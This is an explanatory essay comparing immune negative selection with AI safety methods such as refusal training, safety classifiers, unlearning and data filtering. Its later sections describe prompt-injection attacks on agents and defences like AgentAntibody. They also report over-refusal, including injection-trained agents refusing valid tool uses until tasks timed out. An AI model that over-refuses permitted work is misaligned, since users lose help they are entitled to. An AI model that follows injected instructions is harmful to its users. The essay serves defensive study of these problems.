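# What Negative Selection in Immune Systems Teaches About Making AI Safe by Deletion

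## How immune systems, algorithms and AI developers delete harmful responses

In negative selection, the immune system kills its own cells that react too strongly to the body. This happens mainly in the thymus, an organ in the chest, and it acts on T cells, the white blood cells that recognise infected cells and either kill them or direct other immune cells against them. In 1994, three computer scientists and an immunologist used the process as the basis for the negative selection algorithm, which detects altered files. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also try to make their models safer by training out harmful responses or removing the knowledge those responses depend on. This approach can be called *safety by deletion*.

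Immune systems, algorithms and AI developers all use deletion because each starts with a wide range of possible responses. Future viruses are unpredictable, so the body makes immune cells that recognise random shapes, and some of these cells recognise its own tissue. A program that protects files from unknown kinds of tampering cannot rely on a list of known attacks. A language model is useful because it has learned from an enormous range of text, some of which explains how to hurt people.

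### One T cell's path through the thymus

A T cell begins as a precursor in the bone marrow and migrates to the thymus, where it builds its receptor, the surface protein with which it recognises other cells. The genome has no room for a separate gene for every receptor, so each cell joins gene segments from several families, one from each, and randomly adds or trims a few letters of DNA where the segments meet. The Nobel Prize's *Immune tolerance* (2025), the scientific background to that year's award in medicine, reports that one of the human receptor's two chains draws on families of 54 and 61 segments, and the other on families of about 67, 2 and 14. These segments allow only about six million combinations. The random edits account for most of the increase from there to a theoretical total above 10¹⁵ different receptors. The receptors that an animal actually has make up its repertoire.

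A T cell can detect a virus only through the protein fragments that other cells display. Cells constantly break down the proteins inside them and carry some of the short fragments, called peptides, to their surface, where MHC (major histocompatibility complex) molecules hold them. A T cell's receptor binds a peptide only while an MHC molecule holds it, and it has to fit both. *How does the immune system learn to distinguish between good and evil?* (Kisielow, 2019) treats this double fit as the key to how T cells tell healthy cells from sick or foreign ones. A healthy cell displays peptides from the body's own proteins, and an infected cell displays viral peptides as well. *Self* means whatever the system must tolerate, and *nonself* means everything else, which for a T cell includes peptides from a tumour's mutated proteins.

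One T cell receptor can bind many similar peptides, which immunologists call cross-reactivity. This lets a limited number of T cells cover a much larger number of possible peptides, but a receptor that binds a viral peptide well may also bind one of the body's own. Many microbes have also developed similarities to human cells as camouflage, which makes the two harder to tell apart, according to the Nobel Prize's account for lay readers, *They understood how the immune system is kept in check* (2025).

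The receptors are generated randomly, so no animal can simply inherit a list of the safe ones. Camaglia, Ryvkin and colleagues (2023) infer in *Quantifying changes in the T cell receptor repertoire during thymic development* that each individual must learn to distinguish self from nonself at least partly anew. This learning consists of two tests that both use the body's own peptides.

In positive selection, the young T cell meets thymic cells that display self-peptides on MHC molecules, and it must bind some of these combinations at least weakly. If it cannot, it receives no survival signal and dies, which immunologists call death by neglect. Such a cell is useless rather than dangerous, because a receptor that cannot bind the body's own MHC could never recognize a viral peptide displayed there. The class of MHC that the receptor binds also determines what the cell becomes. A cell that binds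 class I, which is found on cells throughout the body, keeps the surface molecule CD8 and becomes a killer T cell. A cell that binds class II, which is found only on certain immune cells, keeps CD4 and usually becomes a helper T cell.

In negative selection, a T cell that binds a self-peptide too strongly usually dies by apoptosis, the orderly self-destruction of a cell. This is called clonal deletion because all the cell's descendants would have carried the same receptor, so its death removes a whole potential clone. Some strong binders survive, however. The 2026 review *Multifaceted regulation of thymic tolerance by pattern recognition cascades* describes three outcomes. A strong receptor signal combined with a strong second signal from the displaying cell kills the T cell. If a survival cue such as the signalling molecule interleukin-2 also arrives, the cell instead becomes a regulatory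 T cell, which restrains other T cells. If the receptor signal is moderate, the cell matures in the ordinary way.

T cells developing in the thymus would not normally meet proteins made only in the pancreas or the thyroid. Some thymic cells display peptides from all over the body by switching on genes that belong to other tissues, under the control of a protein named AIRE. Two research consortia identified the AIRE gene in 1997 while studying a rare inherited disease in which the immune system attacks several of the patient's own glands. According to the Nobel Prize background, Mark Anderson, Christophe Benoist and Diane Mathis explained the link in 2002 by showing that AIRE exposes developing T cells to these tissue-specific proteins. The review *AIRE's Complex Role Beyond Promiscuous Gene Expression* describes how a T cell's fate depends on how strongly it binds the displayed self-peptides.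 T cells with low affinity die of neglect, those with intermediate affinity survive, and those with very high affinity are deleted or switch to a regulatory role.

Yates (2014), in *Theories and Quantification of Thymic Selection*, reports that 5% or less of candidate T cells reach maturity. Some 75 to 80% fail positive selection, and most estimates are that 20 to 50% of the rest survive negative selection. Out of a hundred candidates, perhaps ten to twenty die because they bind self too strongly, while 75 to 80 die because they hardly bind it at all. So most of the cells the thymus removes are ones that would not be useful. This split is less certain than the total, because Yates also reports one group's estimate that negative selection removes cells at almost six times the rate at which positive selection passes them.

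The surviving T cells enter the bloodstream, one to three million a day in a young adult mouse. Immunologists use the term central tolerance for the tolerance that the thymus produces, mainly by deletion. Some self-reactive cells still escape, though Kisielow concedes that nobody knows how many. Other mechanisms restrain these cells after they leave the thymus, which is called peripheral tolerance, and regulatory T cells are a large part of it. For many years, immunologists believed that central tolerance alone kept T cells from attacking the body's own tissues.

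### Burnet's conjecture and the 1988 mice

The idea of clonal deletion is decades older than the evidence for it. In the 1950s, the immunologist Frank Macfarlane Burnet proposed that each immune cell recognizes only one pattern and that an infection multiplies the cells that fit it. This theory, called clonal selection, had to explain why cells that fit the body itself do not also multiply. Smith (2014), in *Toward a Molecular Understanding of Adaptive Immunity*, quotes Burnet's answer that, at a certain stage of embryonic life, contact with the matching pattern "results in the death of the cell". The Nobel Prize background dates Burnet's inclusion of negative selection to 1962, but the passage Smith quotes predates the 1961 discovery that immunity depends on the thymus. Burnet was thinking of the cells that make antibodies and proposed no mechanism.

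The idea was hard to test because, in a normal repertoire, too few cells carry any one receptor for an experimenter to watch them disappear. In 1987 John Kappler, Philippa Marrack and their colleagues partly solved this problem with an antibody that marked every T cell whose receptor used one particular gene segment. Such cells made up as much as 10 to 20% of the total, and their receptors tended to react to a certain MHC protein. In mice that had the protein, the marked cells were present among immature T cells in the thymus but missing among mature ones. This fitted Burnet's conjecture well, but it did not show that ordinary peptides cause deletion, because the reaction involved a superantigen, a molecule that binds T cell receptors in an abnormal way.

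In 1988, Paweł Kisielow, Harald von Boehmer and colleagues studied mice in which most T cells carried the same known receptor. To create them, they isolated the receptor's genes from a line of killer T cells that came from a female mouse and reacted to HY, a peptide that only males make. They then injected the genes into fertilised eggs. In the resulting animals, the injected genes largely stopped T cells from assembling receptors of their own. The receptor's target was self in males but not in females.

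HY was present in males, and almost all their developing T cells died while they were still immature and carried both CD4 and CD8. Females with the same MHC variant had the same receptor but no HY, and their cells survived, most of them as CD8 cells. Other females had a different MHC variant, which the receptor did not fit. Their cells were not deleted, but they did not mature in significant numbers. Cells with the same receptor thus had all three outcomes, and only the peptide and the MHC molecule varied.

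The males did have T cells in their lymph nodes, but Smith reports that more than 90% of these lacked both CD4 and CD8 or carried very little CD8, the molecule that helps this receptor to bind. Deletion had removed the cells best equipped to react. The group also mixed immature T cells from the transgenic females with male cells in a dish, and the T cells died there too, outside the thymus. Mature T cells with the same receptor multiplied when they met the same peptide. So the same signal kills immature T cells and activates mature ones, and deletion works only during a window in the cell's development. These experiments could not show how complete deletion is in a normal animal, where millions of different receptors meet thousands of self-peptides and many bind them far less well than this one did.

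### The negative selection algorithm

Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, took the deletion step out of this biology and applied it to data. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, calls the paper the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer system. Most virus detectors of the time scanned for the signatures of known viruses, which left machines open to anything new. The 1994 method needs no knowledge of the attack. It works from the protected data alone, which play the part of self, and has three steps:

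1. Generate random strings of symbols as candidate detectors.
2. Compare each candidate with the protected data, and discard every candidate that matches.
3. Keep comparing the data with the detectors that remain. Any match means that the data have changed.

(The paper itself counts two phases, "censoring" for the first two steps and "monitoring" for the last.)

In a small example from the paper, a 32-bit file is split into eight four-bit pieces: 0010, 1000, 1001, 0000, 0100, 0010, 1001 and 0011. A random generator produces the candidates 0111, 1000, 0101 and 1001. The program deletes 1000 and 1001 because they occur in the file, and keeps 0111 and 0101 as detectors. If a virus later flips one bit of the last piece, turning 0011 into 0111, that piece matches a detector and the program reports a change.

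Exact matching is impractical for strings of realistic length because two random strings almost never agree at every position. Forrest and colleagues therefore count two strings as matching if they agree in at least *r* consecutive positions. With 32-bit strings and *r* set to 8, each detector matches about 5% of all possible strings. This is the software equivalent of cross-reactivity, and it causes the same problem. If *r* is set to 2 in the small example, both surviving detectors must also be deleted, because 0111 now matches the piece 0011 and 0101 matches 0100. Looser matching lets each detector cover more strings, but the censoring step then discards more candidates, and the computation required can grow steeply as the protected data grow.

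The algorithm leaves out much of what the thymus does. It has no positive selection, so nothing checks whether a detector is likely to be useful, and it has no counterpart to regulatory T cells. It also depends on clean data at the start. If a virus is already in the file when step 2 runs, the program will treat the virus as self and discard the detectors that would have found it.

### Four ways to delete in a language model

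The methods AI developers use have no obvious origin in immunology, and they delete different things at different stages of a model's development and use. In the first stage, pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights (the many numbers that determine its output) until the model can predict the next word across a huge body of text. Further training shapes how it answers people, and then the developer deploys it in a product. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, describe "defence-in-depth", a strategy in which developers put safeguards at several of these stages because each safeguard is known to fail some of the time.

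**Refusal training** removes a response by teaching a pretrained model to decline harmful requests. In a common form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more probable. If the raters consistently prefer a refusal to a recipe for a nerve agent, the model learns to refuse. Developers extend this with adversarial training, in which they devise attacks that trick the model into complying, then train it to refuse those too. If the model learned the recipe during pretraining, the recipe can remain in the weights.

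**Safety classifiers** are separate models that read what users send, what the main model produces, or both, and flag or block anything that scores as harmful. They run at deployment and don't change the main model, so developers can replace or tighten them without retraining it. This protection works only while developers control the model's inputs and outputs. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights are public, can run it without a classifier.

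**Unlearning** changes the weights of a model that has already learned something dangerous so that it loses that knowledge. Developers typically collect one set of material for the model to forget, such as texts on making pathogens more infectious, and another for it to retain, such as general biology. They then train the model to do badly on the first set while maintaining its performance on the second. If unlearning succeeds, the model has no good answer to give even when someone talks it out of refusing, whereas a model that has only been trained to refuse could still answer.

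**Pretraining data filtering** removes selected material from the training text before pretraining begins, usually with automatic filters, so that the model has no chance to learn from it. It acts earliest of the four methods, and it is the only one that developers have to get right before anybody has seen what the model can do. Bengio and colleagues judge it promising, with some evidence that it works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as producing offensive text. The datasets are so large that it is hard for developers to be sure they have removed every harmful passage. Some abilities are also poor candidates for removal at any stage because their harmful and valuable uses draw on the same skill, as when a model that writes good software can also help to attack it.

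## Which immune failure corresponds to which AI failure

In a comparison between an AI model and the immune system, the T cells could stand for the model's possible responses, from which developers delete the harmful ones. They could also stand for the safeguards around the model, from which developers should delete any that react to harmless requests. Both choices make sense, but they can lead to opposite diagnoses of the same fault.

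In the first reading, a newly pretrained model resembles a set of untested T cells. Its repertoire is everything it could write in reply to a request. Most of these responses are useful, but some would hurt people, much as a self-reactive T cell damages the body it belongs to. Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering correspond to the thymus, which removes self-reactive T cells. The model can still give any harmful response that developers miss, and it loses useful abilities if they delete too widely.

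In the second reading, the repertoire consists of safeguards, harmless requests are self, and harmful requests are nonself. A classifier that fires on a harmless request is like a self-reactive T cell, and it causes over-refusal, which means declining or blocking a harmless request. Some harmful requests may get past every safeguard. Immunologists call the equivalent gap a hole: a foreign peptide that no surviving T cell can recognise. (*Degenerate* is their word for loose binding, and *Degenerate T-cell Recognition of Peptides on MHC Molecules Creates Large Holes* estimates that about a third of foreign peptides provoke no response.)

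| In the immune system | First reading: responses are the repertoire | Second reading: safeguards are the repertoire |
|---|---|---|
| A T cell | A response the model could give | A safeguard, such as a classifier |
| Self | The people the model must not harm | Harmless requests |
| Nonself | The tasks people want done | Harmful requests |
| Negative selection | Refusal training, unlearning or data filtering | Testing safeguards on harmless requests and removing those that react |
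| Too little deletion | Harmful behaviour remains | Over-refusal |
| Too much deletion | The model loses useful abilities | A hole: no remaining safeguard recognises a harmful request |

The second reading has the longer history in computing. It follows from the negative selection algorithm that Forrest and colleagues published in 1994. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) called false alarms "autoimmune responses" and suggested preventing them with a censoring step like the one in the thymus. *Towards Integrated Alignment* (Reis and La Cava, 2025) matched T cell selection to restraining oversensitive detectors of AI misbehaviour, but cautioned that the fields do not correspond one to one.

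### Autoimmunity means too little deletion

Autoimmune disease can follow when the thymus deletes too few T cells. *Central T cell tolerance from sparse peptide sampling* (Meyer, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the inherited disease caused by AIRE mutations as the clearest example. In this disease, T cells that would normally die in the thymus survive and attack several organs.

*Twenty Years of AIRE* describes a mouse experiment that traced dangerous T cells to a fault in the thymus, where they mature. Researchers irradiated normal mice and mice without the Aire gene, then gave them bone marrow, the source of new T cells, from donors of the other type. Only the recipients without Aire developed organ damage, even though their marrow came from normal mice.

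The deletion that prevents autoimmunity also weakens the defence against cancer, because tumours display many of the body's own peptides and some of the T cells that the thymus kills could have attacked those tumours. *Absence of central tolerance in Aire-deficient mice synergizes with immune-checkpoint inhibition* (Benitez, Khalil-Agüero and colleagues, 2020) reports that mice without Aire rejected tumours significantly better than normal mice when both were treated with checkpoint inhibitors, cancer drugs that release a brake on T cells. Several T-cell clones that reacted strongly to the tumour had multiplied in the mice without Aire. The review *Thymic Function and T-Cell Receptor Repertoire Diversity* reports a similar hint in people, in whom one variant of the AIRE gene is associated with protection from melanoma.

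Deleting too much and becoming autoimmune are opposite errors. If over-refusal in a chatbot is autoimmunity, then its developers left too many bad safeguards in place. Calling the chatbot autoimmune and blaming its developers for deleting too much combines the diagnosis from one reading of the analogy with the cause from the other.

### A blocked question about a lab result

Suppose a patient pastes a lab report into a medical chatbot. The report says that a stool culture grew *E. coli* O157, a strain that can cause serious illness. The patient asks what this means and whether the family could catch it, and the chatbot refuses to answer.

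Under the first reading, the developers deleted too much. They wanted to remove responses that would help someone spread a pathogen, but they also removed ordinary medical advice about pathogens. The immune counterpart is a repertoire that has lost useful cells. The remedy is to delete less, for instance by adding patients' questions to the material the model must retain during unlearning.

Under the second reading, the developers deleted too little before release and left in a safeguard that reacts to the bacterium's name. This corresponds to autoimmunity, and the remedy is more negative selection, which means running the safeguards on thousands of ordinary clinical questions, then discarding or narrowing any that fire.

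Developers can find out which reading fits by switching off the classifier and repeating the question. If the model then gives a good answer, the classifier was at fault, as in the second reading. If the model answers but gets the medicine wrong, unlearning or data filtering may have removed necessary knowledge, as in the first.

The model may also know the answer and still decline, probably because of refusal training. This training fits both readings. It made a response less likely, which is deletion in the first sense, but it did so by teaching the model to react to certain requests, and this learned reaction behaves like a detector. Developers cannot remove it as they could a classifier, so they have to retrain the model with harmless questions among the examples it should answer.

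The choice of reading matters most when a team acts on it. A team that classifies a failure as autoimmunity and decides more deletion is needed is right if that means deleting safeguards. If the team adds more refusal training instead, the model will probably block more patients.

### Two designs from 2026

Two recent designs for protecting AI agents apply the second reading. An agent is a model that acts for a user over many steps, such as reading email, opening files and making payments, so an oversensitive safeguard can halt a whole job.

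Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Native Immune System*, propose that developers test every new defence before an agent uses it. The defence may be a plain rule, such as a list of permitted tools, or a small adjustment to the model's internal computation. A component named the Thymus Simulator runs the candidate on a library of benign agent behaviour and calculates an "Autoimmunity Rate":

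autoimmunity rate = benign behaviours blocked ÷ benign behaviours tested

The share of benign behaviours that a defence blocks must stay below a threshold, typically between 0.01 and 0.05. The agent's reasoning must also remain about as consistent with its goal as it was before. With a library of 1,000 benign behaviours and a threshold of 0.01, a defence that blocks eight of them can pass, while one that blocks twelve goes back for revision. This is more lenient than the 1994 algorithm, which discarded a detector after a single match with self.

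The library grows as the agent works. The design also applies the threshold to combinations of defences that adjust the model's weights, which matters because small error rates add up. If twenty defences each independently blocked 1% of benign behaviours, together they would block about 18%.

Shen and colleagues have not measured any of this. Their design is conceptual, and they say they have not yet run large-scale experiments on the autoimmunity rate. They acknowledge that a threshold set too low could leave the agent poorly defended, that one set too high could paralyse it, and that methods for choosing the best value are underdeveloped. There is no evidence yet that their proposed range of 0.01 to 0.05 balances the two errors well.

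*AgentAntibody* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with a system that defends against prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in something the agent will read, such as an email, to make it act against the user's wishes. The paper focuses on attacks that fit the user's instructions. For example, a user asks an agent to handle requests for a quarterly financial report, and an outsider writes to request it. Sending the report would follow the instruction as written, but the user expects the agent to ask before sending an internal document outside the company.

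Each detector, or "antibody", contains a general description of one kind of attack, the conditions that must be present, benign exceptions, a matching threshold and a response, such as asking the user to confirm. The description leaves out names and addresses so that the detector can recognise the same attack in different words, much as cross-reactivity lets one T cell recognise similar peptides. When Weng and colleagues replaced these descriptions with the exact text of past attacks, every attack in one of their three benchmarks succeeded.

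AgentAntibody can start with no detectors. If a user confirms that an attack succeeded and no detector matched it, the system creates one. If the user labels a block as a false positive, the system narrows the detector responsible by adding an exception, tightening the description or raising the threshold. It therefore corrects detectors during use, whereas the thymus deletes most of the dangerous T cells before release.

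The experiments covered four inexpensive models and nine scenarios, with 80 attacks per scenario. The labels came from the benchmarks' scoring programs instead of users, with at most ten of each kind per scenario. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the cumulative attack success rate fell from 35.0% after five attacks to 6.1% after 80. By then the system had stored an average of only 2.44 detectors.

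AgentAntibody also let agents complete more of their ordinary tasks than some stricter defences did. On AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, an agent running GPT-4o-mini completed 70.0% of its tasks when it had no defence and faced no attack. It completed 63.3% with AgentAntibody and only 36.7% with InjecGuard, an existing detector that stopped every attack in that test.

Weng and colleagues combine security and completed work into a single score. AgentAntibody averaged 81.1%, and the best rival averaged 36.6%. Much of this lead comes from a benchmark they built around the problem their system addresses. On AgentDojo, the gap was much smaller, at 79.0% against 70.4%.

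It is less clear from the results how much the false-positive labels helped. In one test, Weng and colleagues stopped the system from revising detectors after creating them. On AgentDyn, a benchmark of longer and more open-ended tasks, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 11.7% to 18.7%, while the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell only slightly, from 53.3% to 51.1%. The test switched off every kind of revision, so it cannot isolate the effect of the labels.

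The choice of response to a match mattered much more for useful work. When any match aborted the whole task, the agent completed only 13.8% of AgentDojo tasks under attack, down from 57.5%. A false match does less damage if it only triggers a question.

Weng and colleagues also tried giving the system a starter set of detectors, which volunteers had written from general security knowledge. Fewer attacks succeeded, but on AgentDyn all four models completed less of their ordinary work, and one model's completion rate fell from 60.0% to 42.2%. A test on benign behaviour like the one Shen and colleagues propose might have caught some of these overbroad detectors before release.

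### Where the comparison misleads

Security researchers were debating whether they could still learn anything from immunology long before language models became widespread. *The Future of Biologically-Inspired Security* (Somayaji, Locasto and Feyereisl, 2007) reports that research on artificial immune systems had largely moved away from computer security. The main strengths of negative selection are that its detectors back one another up and work without central control, but neither was much use in computer defence. There are more specific reasons to doubt that immunology can help with language models.

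The thymus can kill one T cell without changing the next, but a model's responses share weights. Reis and La Cava point out that one artificial neuron may help represent several concepts and a model's representations are often spread across the network. Training against one response can therefore alter others.

*The Autonomy Tax* (2026) reports this kind of damage in three models with seven or eight billion parameters. After training to resist prompt injection, agents refused valid uses of their tools before encountering any threat. Early failures then set off repeated retries, and as many as 99% of tasks timed out. The immune equivalent would be if killing self-reactive T cells changed the receptors of the surviving cells. Shared weights may also make deletion incomplete. The LessWrong essay *Is suppressing AI anti patterns making them more dangerous* argues that suppressed behaviour stays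 in a model as part of its general reasoning capacity.

The precision of the thymus is therefore no reason to expect that refusal training or unlearning can remove one response and leave the rest intact. This objection is weaker against the second reading, because a classifier is separate from the main model. Data filtering falls in between, because a developer can remove documents one by one, but the abilities a model learns from them are not separable in this way.

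A second difference is that the body's proteins are fairly stable and the thymus displays nearly all of them. Meyer and colleagues used gene activity to estimate which self-peptides are present in the thymus and in 29 other tissues. Of the 426,316 peptides, only 0.6% were missing from the thymus, and peptides that were common in the other tissues tended to be common in the thymus too (a correlation of 0.76).

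Developers have no comparable list of acceptable requests. A toxicologist and a poisoner can ask about a lethal dose in identical words. Weng and colleagues observe that one user may welcome a disclosure that another would forbid. Their benchmark pairs legitimate and harmful requests that serve the same broad goal and use the same tool. They tested four existing defences that don't learn a user's limits, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. Three let through at least 98.8% of the attacks. The fourth stopped nearly all of them, but the agent then completed only 3.5% of the legitimate tasks.

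What the immune system treats as self is not perfectly fixed either. According to *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* (2023), tolerance may depend partly on sensitivity to change. Still, a protein doesn't become foreign because of how someone intends to use it.

Because of this difference, one round of testing cannot clear a safeguard permanently. A low autoimmunity rate describes the behaviours in the library and may not hold for other users or for next year's tasks. In the first reading, developers also cannot permanently sort every response into harmful and harmless, since the same answer can be either.

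A third difference is that people who attack AI systems choose their inputs. Participants in the 2007 panel disagreed about how much this matters. Some argued that intelligent attackers who adapt deliberately are harder to repel than anything evolution produces. Others replied that evolved diseases can be very hard to defeat too, and Somayaji and colleagues record no consensus. Human attackers are at least much faster, because a virus needs generations of infection to evolve a way past T cells, while a person can reword a prompt in seconds and see at once whether it worked.

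An earlier attempt to apply immunology to computer security ran into this problem. Forrest proposed that short sequences of system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, could serve as the equivalent of peptides and reveal a program under attack. Other researchers then developed mimicry attacks, in which malicious code imitates the normal sequences.

A low miss rate on sampled inputs does not imply a low miss rate under attack. If a set of safeguards misses one harmful request in a thousand, an attacker who finds that request can send it every time, and it will work against every copy of the system. People are better protected in this respect because their MHC molecules differ, so a pathogen that evades one person's immune system may not evade another's, as Somayaji and colleagues explained in 1997. The same caution applies to AgentAntibody's results, because its tests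 used a fixed set of attacks that nobody revised to get around its detectors.

Finally, the immune system can work despite losses that AI developers may not be able to accept. The critical position in the 2007 panel was that cells, and even individuals, are disposable in living systems, whereas a bank or an army cannot tolerate routine breaches of single machines. The 1997 paper had already warned that the immune system serves only survival, and that engineers who imitate it may inherit unsuitable assumptions. An error rate low enough to keep a species alive may be far too high for a model that could help one user build a weapon.

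## The view that deleting on a small sample gives most of the protection

A T cell has only a few days in the thymus, too little time to meet every self-peptide it could later attack. Meyer and colleagues argue that deletion still gives most of the protection. In their model, letting each T cell sample about 10% of self-peptides at random prevents about 90% of the self-reactivity there would be without deletion. If the same held for AI, developers could make a model mostly safe by testing a modest sample of its behaviour and training away the harm they found.

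The argument comes from machine learning, where a program trained on some examples has to handle others it has never seen. This ability, called generalisation, requires that the training examples resemble the ones the program will face later and that similar examples tend to have the same right answer.

### How a few encounters can stand for many

For T cells, the first condition means that peptides common in the body should also be common in the thymus. Meyer and colleagues cut the full set of human proteins into overlapping pieces nine amino acids long, which gave 11.1 million peptides. They predicted which of these the most common MHC variant would display, then ignored the three positions that matter least to a T cell receptor. This left 426,316 self-peptides, which they used to compare the thymus with 29 other tissues.

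Some of these peptides were more than ten million times as abundant as others. Peptides that are abundant in the thymus tend to be abundant elsewhere too (the correlation of 0.76), so the peptides a T cell would meet most often in the body are also the ones it is most likely to have met already in the thymus.

Cross-reactivity satisfies the second condition. Any self-peptide within a T cell's binding range will trigger the cell's deletion, even if it is not the peptide the cell binds best. To estimate these ranges, Meyer and colleagues used BATMAN, a program that predicts whether a receptor will still bind a peptide after some of the peptide's amino acids change. They set the program so that a typical receptor binds about 1,000 of the 64 million possible peptides six amino acids long.

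Human self-peptides also cluster. A receptor whose best match is a self-peptide can bind 44 other self-peptides on average, compared with 12 if self-peptides were scattered at random. Each of these gives another chance to delete the T cell carrying that receptor. Clustering helps protect rare peptides too, because their neighbours are about as abundant as the neighbours of common ones. A T cell that best fits a rare peptide may die after meeting a similar but common one.

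### The chance that a T cell escapes

The model reduces deletion to a short formula. Let *T* be the share of the thymus's peptides, by abundance, that a receptor can bind. If the T cell draws one peptide at random, the chance that it binds is *T*, and the chance that it survives is 1 − *T*. If it makes *k* independent draws, it has to survive every one:

survival probability = (1 − T)ᵏ

The table gives the result for three values of *T*. The example uses 5,000 draws for simplicity, which is fewer than Meyer and colleagues think a T cell makes. Their range includes 100,000 draws, which would expose the cell to only about 58,000 different peptides because common ones come up repeatedly.

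| Share of thymic peptides the receptor binds (T) | Survival after 5,000 draws | Survival after 100,000 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 (one in a thousand) | 0.7% | practically zero |
| 0.0001 (one in ten thousand) | 61% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.000001 (one in a million) | 99.5% | 90% |

A T cell that binds one peptide in a thousand is almost always deleted, while one that binds only one in a million nearly always survives. More sampling helps most with the cells in between. The thymus would need about 690,000 draws per cell to delete even half of the one-in-a-million cells.

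Some experimental evidence supports the role of abundance. Bains, van Santen and colleagues (2013), in *Models of Self-Peptide Sampling by Developing T Cells Identify Candidate Mechanisms*, analysed data from mice in which researchers could raise or lower the amount of one peptide in the thymus. When the peptide was scarce, T cells with a receptor for it matured normally. At moderate levels more of them became regulatory T cells, and at high levels they died.

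The same data suggest that the rule for deleting a T cell is more complicated than a single fatal match. Bains and colleagues rejected a model in which a cell's fate depends on testing one peptide at a time. The results fitted better if the cell adds up several signals, or if its sensitivity changes as it matures. Meyer and colleagues use the simpler single-match rule, which makes the mathematics manageable but may wrongly predict the fate of individual cells.

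### How many self-peptides one T cell meets

The number of draws is hard to measure directly, so Meyer and colleagues estimated it by simulation. They started from imaging of thymus tissue, which suggested that a T cell meets about five peptide-presenting cells an hour. The T cell can be deleted for roughly two days, so it meets about 240 of them. Each presenting cell has some 250,000 MHC molecules but displays only 100 to 3,000 different peptides on them. In the simulations, one T cell encountered 20,000 to 200,000 of the roughly 426,000 self-peptides.

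Several earlier estimates are lower. *Thymic selection of T-cell receptors as an extreme value problem* (2009) estimated that a T cell meets 1,000 to 10,000 self-peptides on MHC molecules. In *Quorum sensing allows T cells to discriminate between self and nonself* (2013), Butler, Kardar and Chakraborty modelled both the training of T cells and their later responses. They inferred the number of self-peptides a cell meets in training from how rarely mature T cells recognise a given peptide, because a cell that has survived more self-peptides should be able to bind fewer peptides of any kind. *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* reports their estimate as about 7,000 peptides, or 2 to 10% of self.

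The number of presenting cells a T cell meets is uncertain. *Towards a quantitative theory of tolerance* gives about 500, because it counts the whole four or five days a T cell spends in the thymus. *Rare event simulation in immune biology* (2014) gives a possible figure of more than 2,000 if each meeting lasts three minutes. The percentage of self-peptides that T cells encounter is even less certain, because it also depends on the total number of self-peptides. MIT's *Quorum sensing (Peripheral tolerance)*, a set of lecture notes on the 2013 model, assumes 70%.

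These differences matter more for some T cells than for others. With only 7,000 draws, a receptor that binds one thymic peptide in a thousand would still have less than a 0.1% chance of surviving, and one that binds one in a million would escape under either estimate. But half of the receptors that bind one in ten thousand would survive 7,000 draws, while almost none would survive 100,000. If Butler and colleagues are right, deletion still removes the T cells that react to the most common peptides, but the total protection is probably lower than Meyer and colleagues calculate. They don't report protection for fewer than 20,000 different peptides.

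### Why deleting 58% of receptors can prevent 92% of the damage

In the model, deletion reduced self-reactivity by more than 80% when each T cell encountered 20,000 different peptides, about 5% of the total, and by more than 95% when each encountered 100,000, or 23%. At 60,000 peptides, deletion reduced self-reactivity by 91.6% but removed only 58.1% of the self-reactive receptor types.

These two results are compatible because they are calculated differently. The 58.1% figure gives every self-reactive receptor equal weight, while the 91.6% figure weights each one by the damage it could do. Meyer and colleagues measure that damage as the total abundance, outside the thymus, of the self-peptides the receptor can bind. Deletion mostly removes receptors that bind common peptides, and these receptors account for most of the potential damage.

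Suppose there are ten self-reactive receptors. Six each bind a peptide that makes up one thousandth of the total, and four each bind a peptide that makes up one millionth, with the same shares in the thymus and the rest of the body. After 5,000 draws, nearly all of the first group are gone and nearly all of the second group remain. Deletion has removed about 60% of the receptors, but the average survivor can do about 98% less damage than the average receptor could before.

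Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where Meyer works, confused the two measures in its press release *Does your immune system learn like AI?* (2026). The laboratory reported that the thymus can delete 90% of self-reactive T cells, but in the model the thymus deletes 35 to 70% of self-reactive receptor types, depending on how many peptides each cell samples.

Deleting every self-reactive T cell would be undesirable anyway. In the model, 52.8 million of the 64 million possible receptors bind at least one self-peptide, so a thymus that tested every T cell against every self-peptide would delete more than 80% of the repertoire. Meyer and colleagues add that T cells would take far longer to develop, and that pathogens could evolve to exploit the fixed gaps in the repertoire.

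They also tested how much each condition contributes. Protection fell by 5 to 20% when every peptide was equally abundant in the model's thymus, and by 10 to 30% when they shuffled the abundances at random. Without cross-reactivity there was almost no protection, because a T cell would die only if it happened to draw its single best match.

However, the damage measure does not account for how much harm an attack would do. A peptide that only one gland makes will usually count for less than one found throughout the body, even if losing that gland would be disabling.

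Even with 92% protection, a person is very unlikely to avoid every self-reaction. Levine (2014), in a commentary on the model by Butler and colleagues, combined the small chance of a self-reaction across about a million different receptors and all the self-peptides they might meet, and found a probability of roughly one in 10,000 that none would react. Something else must keep these leftover reactions from becoming disease, and Butler and colleagues proposed quorum sensing, in which T cells attack only when enough of them respond together.

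### Removing AIRE from the model

Meyer and colleagues checked their model against autoimmune polyglandular syndrome type 1 (APS-1), the disease that AIRE mutations cause. Its characteristic signs are persistent yeast infections of the skin and mucous membranes, underactive parathyroid glands and failing adrenal glands, and it can also affect the liver and pancreas. If the model is right, removing AIRE's contribution from the thymus should leave these tissues less protected than others.

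To test this, Meyer and colleagues removed 3,361 genes, the human counterparts of those that Aire controls in mice, from the model's thymus and left the rest of the body unchanged. The thymus lost about 15% of its peptides. They then picked out the receptors with more than a 98% chance of surviving. The self-peptides these receptors bind were 1.6 times as abundant in tissues affected by APS-1 as in other tissues. There was no significant difference across all self-peptides.

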